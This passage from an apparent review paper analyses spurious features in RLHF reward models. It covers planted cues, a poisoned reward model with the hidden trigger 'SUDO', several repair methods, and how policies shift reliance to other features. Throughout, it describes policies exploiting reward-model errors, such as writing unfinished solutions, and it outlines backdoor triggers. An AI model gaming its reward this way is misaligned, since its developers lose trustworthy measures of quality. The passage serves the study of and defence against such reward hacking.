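The adversary may help for a reason outside the causal account. The reversed gradient also reaches the main network, which the two parts share. The opener is the easiest thing for the adversary to use, so the main network may learn to represent it more weakly, and both parts would receive less of it. Testing this would require measuring how well a simple classifier can detect the opener in the embedding and in each part.

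Knowing the feature in advance gave surprisingly little advantage. ODIN and the MMD penalty were given the opener as the feature to correct for, and they reached 66.7% and 67.1% on the same HH test. InfoRM, which was not given the feature, scored about the same. Yang and colleagues ran these comparisons themselves, and ODIN was designed for length, so another group might get better results from both methods.

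They call this a test of sycophancy, but the opener "Sure, here is the response:" does not agree with anything the user has claimed. A reward model could ignore the opener and still prefer answers that confirm a user's mistake.

They also ran PPO only on ordinary data, not on the planted data. In mathematics, the policy trained with CausalRM got 74.0% of problems right on data like the training set, compared with 67.8% for the policy trained with the ordinary reward model and 66.9% before PPO. The InfoRM policy fell to 48.0%, because it increasingly wrote unfinished solutions without the required final-answer format. InfoRM was the second most robust of the four reward models to the planted opener, so a policy can still find other ways to exploit a reward model that is robust to one cue. However, the two tests used different tasks, and InfoRM might behave differently in dialogue.

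### Replacing scores with ranks

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) changes the reward that the policy receives. An answer's calibrated reward is the probability that it outscores a fresh answer from the starting policy to the same prompt, with a tie counting as half. The paper estimates this probability from 100 sampled answers per prompt, so an answer that beats 87 of them gets 0.87. With 95% confidence, the estimates for all answers to a prompt are all within 0.14 of their true values at once. The calibrated reward lies between 0 and 1, and it does not change if someone rescales the original scores or applies any other increasing function to them.

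Calibration limits how much a phrase can earn. Suppose 5% of the starting policy's answers to a prompt contain a phrase, and the reward model ranks all of them above the rest. Their calibrated rewards then lie between 0.95 and 1, whether the bonus for the phrase is 5 points or 50. Under the reweighting formula from the theory section, the phrase's new frequency is

(e^(1/β) − e^(0.95/β)) / (e^(1/β) − 1),

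which is 7.7% at β = 1 and 39% at β = 0.1. In their experiments, Balashankar and colleagues used values of β from 0.01 to 0.09, at which the frequency would be between 99% and 43%. Calibration therefore weakens the incentive to use the phrase but doesn't remove it, and a small β can restore nearly all of the exploitation.

They also tested calibration with planted cues, adding "Sorry, I can't help you with that" to the start of preferred answers in harmlessness data and "Sure" in helpfulness data. On a test with the cues reversed, calibrated reward models were more accurate than uncalibrated ones. The researchers show this result only in a chart, and they don't state the figures or the share of answers they altered.

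This gain is hard to reconcile with their theory. Their Lemma 2 proves that calibration never reverses the order of two answers to the same prompt, and a reversed-cue test compares exactly such pairs. Exact calibration therefore cannot make a wrong ranking right, but it can turn it into a tie, for instance when both answers outscore all 100 samples. If a tie counts as half right, accuracy rises wherever the uncalibrated model is wrong more often than right. Balashankar and colleagues also mention training calibrated reward models alongside the uncalibrated ones, and that extra training may have changed some rankings.

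The harmlessness phrase is also a poor example of a spurious feature. Refusing a harmful request often makes an answer better, so a reward model may learn to reward the refusal even if the phrase isn't planted. "Sure" is closer to the stock phrases in other studies.

### Correcting a poisoned reward model from the inside

Both corrections in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* work on a trained reward model without retraining it. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the reward model's internal state into a much longer list of numbers (16,384 here), most of which are zero for any given answer. Each number is meant to represent one recognisable property of the text, whereas the original state mixes many properties together.

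Both corrections require example pairs in original and altered form. The first, feature steering, finds the 200 numbers in the list that rise most on average when an answer is altered, and reduces them almost to zero whenever the reward model scores an answer. The second, residual correction, adds to the score a learned adjustment calculated from the whole list. The adjustment is trained to restore the correct ranking on altered pairs and to stay near zero on the originals.

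One of the test models is the publicly released reward model whose training data other researchers had poisoned to study hidden cues. Its hidden cue is the word "SUDO", inserted into the prompt just before the assistant's answer, with both answers left unchanged. This was the only feature planted in the training data; the appended phrases and the rewording were added at test time. The test used only pairs on which the alteration had reversed the model's preference, so the model's accuracy before any correction was 0%.

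| Alteration | Test data | Correct after steering | Correct after residual correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden cue | Harmlessness | 95.1% | 21.3% |
| Hidden cue | Truthfulness | 95.5% | 91.5% |
| Appended phrases | Harmlessness | 50.4% | 92.0% |
| Appended phrases | Truthfulness | 26.0% | 100.0% |
| Rewording | Harmlessness | 35.4% | 26.6% |
| Rewording | Truthfulness | 31.6% | 75.4% |

Steering restored nearly all the rankings that the hidden cue had reversed, while keeping at least 94% of the original rankings correct. Steering the reward model's activations directly, without the autoencoder, restored no more than 2%. The hidden cue seems to activate a small, distinct set of features, which a fixed correction can switch off. The learned adjustment did better on appended phrases, but on the hidden cue it restored only 21.3% of rankings in one dataset and 91.5% in the other, so a developer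 could not rely on it for a new kind of data.

Steering can make unpoisoned models less accurate. Steering with features chosen for rewording lowered the four-billion-parameter Skywork model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83.0% to 59.6%, while the learned adjustment left it at 83.0%.

Both corrections need examples of the alteration, so the developer must already have seen the problem. To test how far the corrections carry over, the researchers wrote new warnings and endorsements with a different vocabulary, in the style of editorial notes. On the larger Skywork model, the learned adjustment restored 68.7% of rankings for the new phrases, compared with 81.3% for the kind it had trained on. The adjustment is therefore useful against variations on a known trick. A secret word like "SUDO" is harder to correct, because a developer who doesn't know the word cannot collect the examples. The researchers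 did not test whether a correction built from other alterations would disable such a word.

### What each test covered

Only the MMD penalty has results from a planted-feature test of a trained policy. The table lists ODIN with the test that Yang and colleagues ran on it.

| Method | Feature planted in training | Must the developer name it in advance? | Did the planted test reach a policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
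| MMD penalty (Wang and colleagues) | "Yes, you are right."; concepts in reviews | Yes | Yes, with PPO |
| ODIN | "Sure, here is the response:" | Yes | No |
| InfoRM | "Sure, here is the response:" | No | No |
| CausalRM (Yang and colleagues) | "Sure, here is the response:" | No | No |
| Calibration (Balashankar and colleagues) | "Sure"; "Sorry, I can't help you with that" | No | No |
| Feature steering and residual correction (*Preference Instability in Reward Models*) | "SUDO" in the prompt | Yes, through example pairs | No |

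## Whether a repair removes the reliance or moves it to another feature

A repair that passes its planted test has made the reward model less responsive to one feature, but the policy still trains on everything else the reward model rewards. InfoRM, for example, resisted the planted opener, yet the policy trained with it on mathematics increasingly left its solutions unfinished. Lamparth and colleagues study a general form of this problem, which they call reward bias substitution, in which a developer removes the reward for one feature and the trained policy then changes on another feature correlated with it.

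### Reliance as a regression coefficient

Their analysis starts from a list of features that someone can measure in any answer, such as length, stated confidence and agreement with the user. It also needs a fixed collection of prompts and answers, the audit set, which could be a public benchmark. On the audit set, they find the weighted sum of the features that comes closest to the reward model's scores by least squares:

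r ≈ g₁φ₁ + g₂φ₂ + … + g_Kφ_K.

Here φᵢ is the value of feature i, and the coefficient gᵢ is the linear reliance on it. The first section defined reliance as the score change between two versions of the same answer. Linear reliance instead compares different answers and adjusts only for the features on the list. If longer answers are also better organised and the list has no measure of organisation, the coefficient for length includes part of organisation's effect on the score.

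The simplest repair subtracts the feature's contribution from every score:

r′ = r − gᵢφᵢ.

Subtracting a feature's fitted linear term from the reward makes that feature's coefficient exactly zero on the audit set and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. The repair therefore always passes an audit of that feature on the same data. Length penalties and several other published repairs have roughly this form. Repairs that add training pairs work differently, but their effect on the policy can go wrong in the same ways.

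### A worked example

Suppose a reward model gives one point per unit of length, one per unit of stated confidence and one per unit of quality, while users care only about quality. A unit is one standard deviation across the starting policy's answers, and all three features average zero before training. Long answers tend to hedge, so length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5. Long answers are also slightly better, so length and quality have a correlation of 0.3. Confidence and quality are uncorrelated.

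If the features are normally distributed and β is 1, the reweighting formula from the theory section shifts each feature's average by the sum of the reward weights times their correlations with that feature. For example, average length shifts by 1 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. The repair removes the reward for length and changes nothing else.

| Average after training | Original reward | Length repaired |
|---|---|---|
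| Length | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Confidence | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Quality | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The answers get shorter, as the developer intended, but confidence doubles and quality falls. The reward for confidence is one point per unit in both columns. Originally, the reward for length favoured long, hedged answers, which cancelled half the effect of the reward for confidence. Quality falls because the reward for length had also favoured somewhat better answers.

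### Classes of outcome

Lamparth and colleagues classify a repair by comparing the policies trained on the original and repaired rewards. They measure the change in true quality and check whether the average of any other spurious feature changed.

| Change in quality | No other spurious feature changed | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
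| Stays the same | Silent non-op | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

The worked example is a harmful substitution. Another label, audit-distribution sensitivity, covers repairs whose class depends on the audit set used to estimate the coefficient. In one simulation where the reward included a squared term, moving the audit set's average length from 0 to −1.5 changed the estimated coefficient from 1.0 to −1.4, and the same repair procedure produced a contaminated success instead of a harmful substitution.

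A successful repair counts as contaminated if it changes another spurious feature, even if that feature declines. In a separate simulation, two spurious features with a correlation of 0.5 both raised the reward. The repair was labelled a contaminated success because the second feature declined, although this meant the policy exploited both features less. A repair that completely stops a policy from using a harmless stock phrase still counts as a "silent non-op" if quality doesn't change.

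### Why no audit score can separate the outcomes

In their central theorem, Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from a fixed audit set, such as ranking accuracy, win rate or the coefficient itself, can always distinguish a successful mitigation from a contaminated success, a harmful substitution or an overcorrection. This holds even for a benchmark that includes the true quality of every answer.

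The proof changes only the starting policy and keeps the audit set, reward model, repair and β fixed. The reward is again the sum of length, confidence and quality, and the repair removes length. The three features are uncorrelated in the audit set. The table uses the same construction at β = 1, but reverses the sign of one correlation so that confidence rises instead of falling.

| Starting policy | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
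|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| C | −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four cases have the same audit answers, the same pre-repair and post-repair scores, and the same true quality for each answer, so every audit score is identical across the four rows. The outcomes differ because they depend on which features occur together in the answers each starting policy writes, and the audit set doesn't contain that information.

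The construction assumes that training reaches the exact optimum of reward minus KL penalty. It also treats an answer as three numbers with a bell-shaped distribution, but only to get exact formulas. The most important assumption is that the audit set differs from the starting policy's own answers. If the two are the same and β is known, a developer can weight each audit answer by e^(r/β) before the repair and e^(r′/β) after it to estimate how both policies will behave. That estimate becomes unreliable when training concentrates on answers the starting policy rarely writes.

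The theorem shows that audit scores can fail, but not that they usually do. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models with varying amounts of label noise and optimised a policy against each. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-n sampling and 0.61 with those of PPO. Audit scores therefore give a developer some useful evidence, but they aren't enough to certify a particular repair.

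Rankings also don't reflect changes in the scale of the scores. In the example, removing length lowers the standard deviation of the audit-set scores from 1.73 to 1.41, so the same β restrains the policy about 22% more strongly relative to the scores. This weaker incentive alone may cause some of the change in the policy.

### Measuring the trained policies

The second theorem shows that measuring true quality and every spurious feature in the answers of both optimised policies is enough to identify the class of outcome. The proof is short because these quantities define the classes. The theorem is useful in practice because it specifies what developers should report.

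The method is demanding because the developer needs a measure of true quality that doesn't share the reward model's errors, and a complete list of spurious features. With a partial list, the developer can claim at most that no substitution occurred among the measured features. The method also compares averages, so it misses a policy that becomes much more confident on half its answers and much less confident on the other half.

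The researchers recommend applying the repaired reward model to at least two starting policies of different origin, through best-of-n sampling or a short reinforcement-learning run. They suggest tracking at least length, confidence and agreement, along with the spread of the scores before and after the repair.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues tested for substitution with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that scores several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that beat the group's average. The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the reward model was an eight-billion-parameter Skywork model, and the prompts came from UltraFeedback. The training reward was

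reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100),

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. At λ = 8, an answer that is 100 tokens shorter gains eight points. They trained four runs with different random seeds at each setting, for 600 steps each, with four answers per prompt and a limit of 256 tokens.

The table gives averages over the four runs. MMLU is a multiple-choice test, and TriviaQA consists of open-ended factual questions. For TriviaQA, the policy also stated its confidence in each answer. The ranking row gives the probability that the policy stated higher confidence in a correct answer than in a wrong one.

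| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Confidence ranks correct above wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

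The penalty shortened the answers without affecting MMLU, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would call it a success. At the highest setting, however, TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points. The 95% interval was 29% to 52%, compared with 53% to 58% without the penalty, so the runs varied widely but the loss is clear. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence unchanged, which rules out GRPO itself as the cause.

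The evidence that the policy moved towards confidence is weaker. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy widened from 24 points to 43, but 15 of those 19 points came from lower accuracy and only four from higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues did not check whether the reward model's scores rose with stated confidence in these answers, or whether the penalised policy refused more questions. Much of the result could be due to overcorrection, in which the penalty discourages useful working.

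The penalty was also strong relative to the problem it was meant to solve, since unpenalised training had lengthened answers by only 12 tokens. At λ = 4, which returned answers to roughly their starting length, the loss of accuracy was within the noise. Clear harm appeared at λ = 8, where answers were well below their original length.

### Reward models that already penalise length

The results in *One Bias After Another* help explain why repairing a length bias is likely to cause trouble with confidence. The paper added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of answers and compared the scores. All five reward models preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. When the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Hedges also add length, so a length penalty and a reward model's preference for direct answers both push the policy to drop them.

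The same work found that developers had overcorrected for length. For each school mathematics problem, the researchers collected a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a verbose version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model with no length bias should prefer each correct version to the wrong answer equally often. The older DeBERTa model did much better when the correct answer was verbose. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, did worse when it was verbose, and sometimes chose the wrong answer over it.

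The proposed repair works inside the reward model. The researchers subtract the average internal state for concise correct answers from the average for verbose ones, which gives a direction p associated with verbosity. They then remove that direction from the state h of every answer before the model calculates its score:

h′ = h − (p·h)p.

This repair reduced the biases related to length, expressed doubt and answer position. It worked poorly on biases toward agreeing with the user and toward particular models' writing styles, which a single direction does not capture well.

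### Two length repairs on five reward models

Lamparth and colleagues compared this probe with a calibration method by Huang and colleagues, which fits a smooth curve of score against length across all answers and subtracts it from the scores. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model selected its highest-scoring answer before and after each repair.

The calibration nearly eliminated the correlation between score and length across all AlpacaEval prompts together, reducing its average size from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n sampling compares only answers to the same prompt, and there the average size rose from 0.103 to 0.116. The table gives the correlation within prompts and the length-corrected win rate of the repaired model's choices against the original model's.

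| Reward model | Correlation, original | After calibration | After probe | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

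On school mathematics, the calibration had the opposite side effect, and all five reward models favoured longer answers to the same problem. Differences between prompts would explain both results. If AlpacaEval prompts that call for long answers also tend to get high scores, the curve rises with length because of the prompts, and subtracting it penalises long answers to every prompt. If hard mathematics problems get long solutions and low scores, the curve falls with length, and subtracting it rewards long answers.

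The probe brought the correlation within prompts closer to zero for all five models and improved the win rate for four. For the AllenAI model, it produced the largest loss in the table even though the remaining correlation was almost zero, so a small correlation with the targeted feature did not guarantee better choices. Most of the other changes are small, and the calibration used one untuned setting. The researchers did not measure confidence or agreement in the selected answers, so these results show a gap between an audit and an optimised policy but do not show that the reliance moved to another feature.

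### How length and agreement are connected

Whether a length repair makes a policy more or less agreeable depends on how length and agreeableness are correlated. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts where the community had judged the poster to be at fault. A language model labelled whether each answer endorsed the poster's behaviour.

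Endorsing answers were 124.5 characters shorter than the others after controlling for the model and the post (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0). When the researchers instead used a yes-or-no verdict that each model had given separately, the difference was 15 characters and could have been chance. Disagreeing tactfully probably takes more words than agreeing, so a length penalty could raise agreement on prompts like these, though it did not do so measurably in the GRPO experiment.

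*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), by Beigi and colleagues, trains a hacker policy to get high scores by exploiting a reward model's errors. An auditor network learns to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal state. Because a high score alone does not prove exploitation, the method treats a hacker's answer as suspect only if it outscores the preferred answer and differs from it in a direction unlike the usual difference between chosen and rejected answers.

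According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary, exploits based on length and on agreement occupied nearly the same region of the reward model's internal state. A detector trained on one kind also detected the other, and a policy that learned to exploit only one increased both. The length exploit here was verbosity, so longer answers agreed more, whereas in the Reddit data the agreeing answers were shorter. The sign of the link between length and agreement, which separates the rows in the theorem's table, varies with the prompts and the policy.

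### Thirty published repairs

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on repairing reward models or preference training and found that none reported enough information to certify a successful mitigation by their standard.

- Five showed quality falling in at least one setting. For two of these, the evidence comes from the best-of-n tests above, and one of the two is the probe that some of the same researchers had developed.
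- Twelve reported better policies but did not measure enough other features to exclude substitution.
- Thirteen did not isolate the repair's effect on a policy's quality, or did not measure it.

One of the five, by Singhal and colleagues, balanced the training data by length. The correlation between score and length on one dataset fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance.

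The twelve include four repairs from the earlier sections. Wang and colleagues reported no measurements of untargeted features in the policy for their MMD penalty, nor did Kim and colleagues for their length pairs. Liu and colleagues tracked length, which their method already targets. Srivastava and colleagues tracked length and also refusals of harmless requests, which rose by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points under best-of-n selection. When a repair fails this strict standard, the published numbers are equally consistent with the repair removing the reliance and with it moving the reliance to another feature, so failing is not evidence that the repair did harm.

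### What a planted cue can stand for

The planted tests have a similar gap, since none of the groups below repaired one feature and then reported how often a trained policy showed a different, untargeted one. Wang, Yang, Liu and their respective colleagues measured only accuracy and the planted feature. Zhang and colleagues tracked both bold type and lists, and Ferrara and colleagues tracked gender-coded and race-coded names, but in each case they had planted both features. Moya and colleagues came closest to testing for substitution, since their measure of reliance adds up several spurious features. In their example, a tie lowers the weight on hotel lobbies and raises the weight on new buildings, which is a small case of substitution.

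An experiment with a standard planted phrase is unlikely to show a repair moving the reliance to another feature. The experimenter inserts the phrase according to the label, without regard to the answer's length, tone or confidence, so its correlation with those features in the policy's answers is likely to be small. In the worked example, if the correlations are zero, confidence and quality don't change when the bonus disappears. A planted phrase is a good stand-in for a feature that is easy to detect and unrelated to the rest of the answer, such as a signature or a secret trigger word.

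A planted phrase is a poor stand-in for length because the phrase never makes an answer better, while length is partly informative about quality. Removing all reliance on the phrase is therefore the right goal, but removing all reliance on length can discard useful explanations. Lamparth and colleagues suggest subtracting only a fraction of the feature's contribution and measuring quality at several fractions. If some fraction improves on the original policy, the full repair was too strong, and if none does, the repair was removing something useful.

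Using a matched-pair test, Zhang and colleagues found that five unaltered preference models strongly preferred several formats, such as bold type and lists. But in most of their planted runs, they added one format at a time to data that contained no others. In a natural model, the format preferences coexist and overlap with thoroughness. Removing the reward for lists would leave the rewards for bold type and length in place, and some of the original preference may have been deserved. High win rates in the planted runs therefore do not show how a repair would behave when several preferences overlap.

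Planted tests still have an advantage over natural data because the theorem on measuring trained policies requires a list of spurious features and a measure of true quality. Nobody has either with certainty for ordinary preference data, but in a task such as choosing hotels, the experimenters have both because they wrote the rule for which hotel is better. Planted tests also allow a fair comparison between repairs, since every method is tested on the same cue at the same strength.

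Experimenters could keep these advantages and test for substitution by planting two correlated features and repairing one. Suppose a phrase and bold type always appear together, on the chosen answer in 80% of pairs. As in the five-item test in the theory section, a simple model trained from zero would split the total bonus of 1.39 equally between the two features. If the developer then retrains with a penalty that forces the phrase's bonus to zero, the repair would look completely successful in a test that counted only the phrase, but the whole 1.39 would move to bold type. For a starting policy that uses bold type in 5% of its answers, independently of the phrase, the optimal frequency of bold type at β = 1 would rise from 9.5% before the repair to 17% after it.
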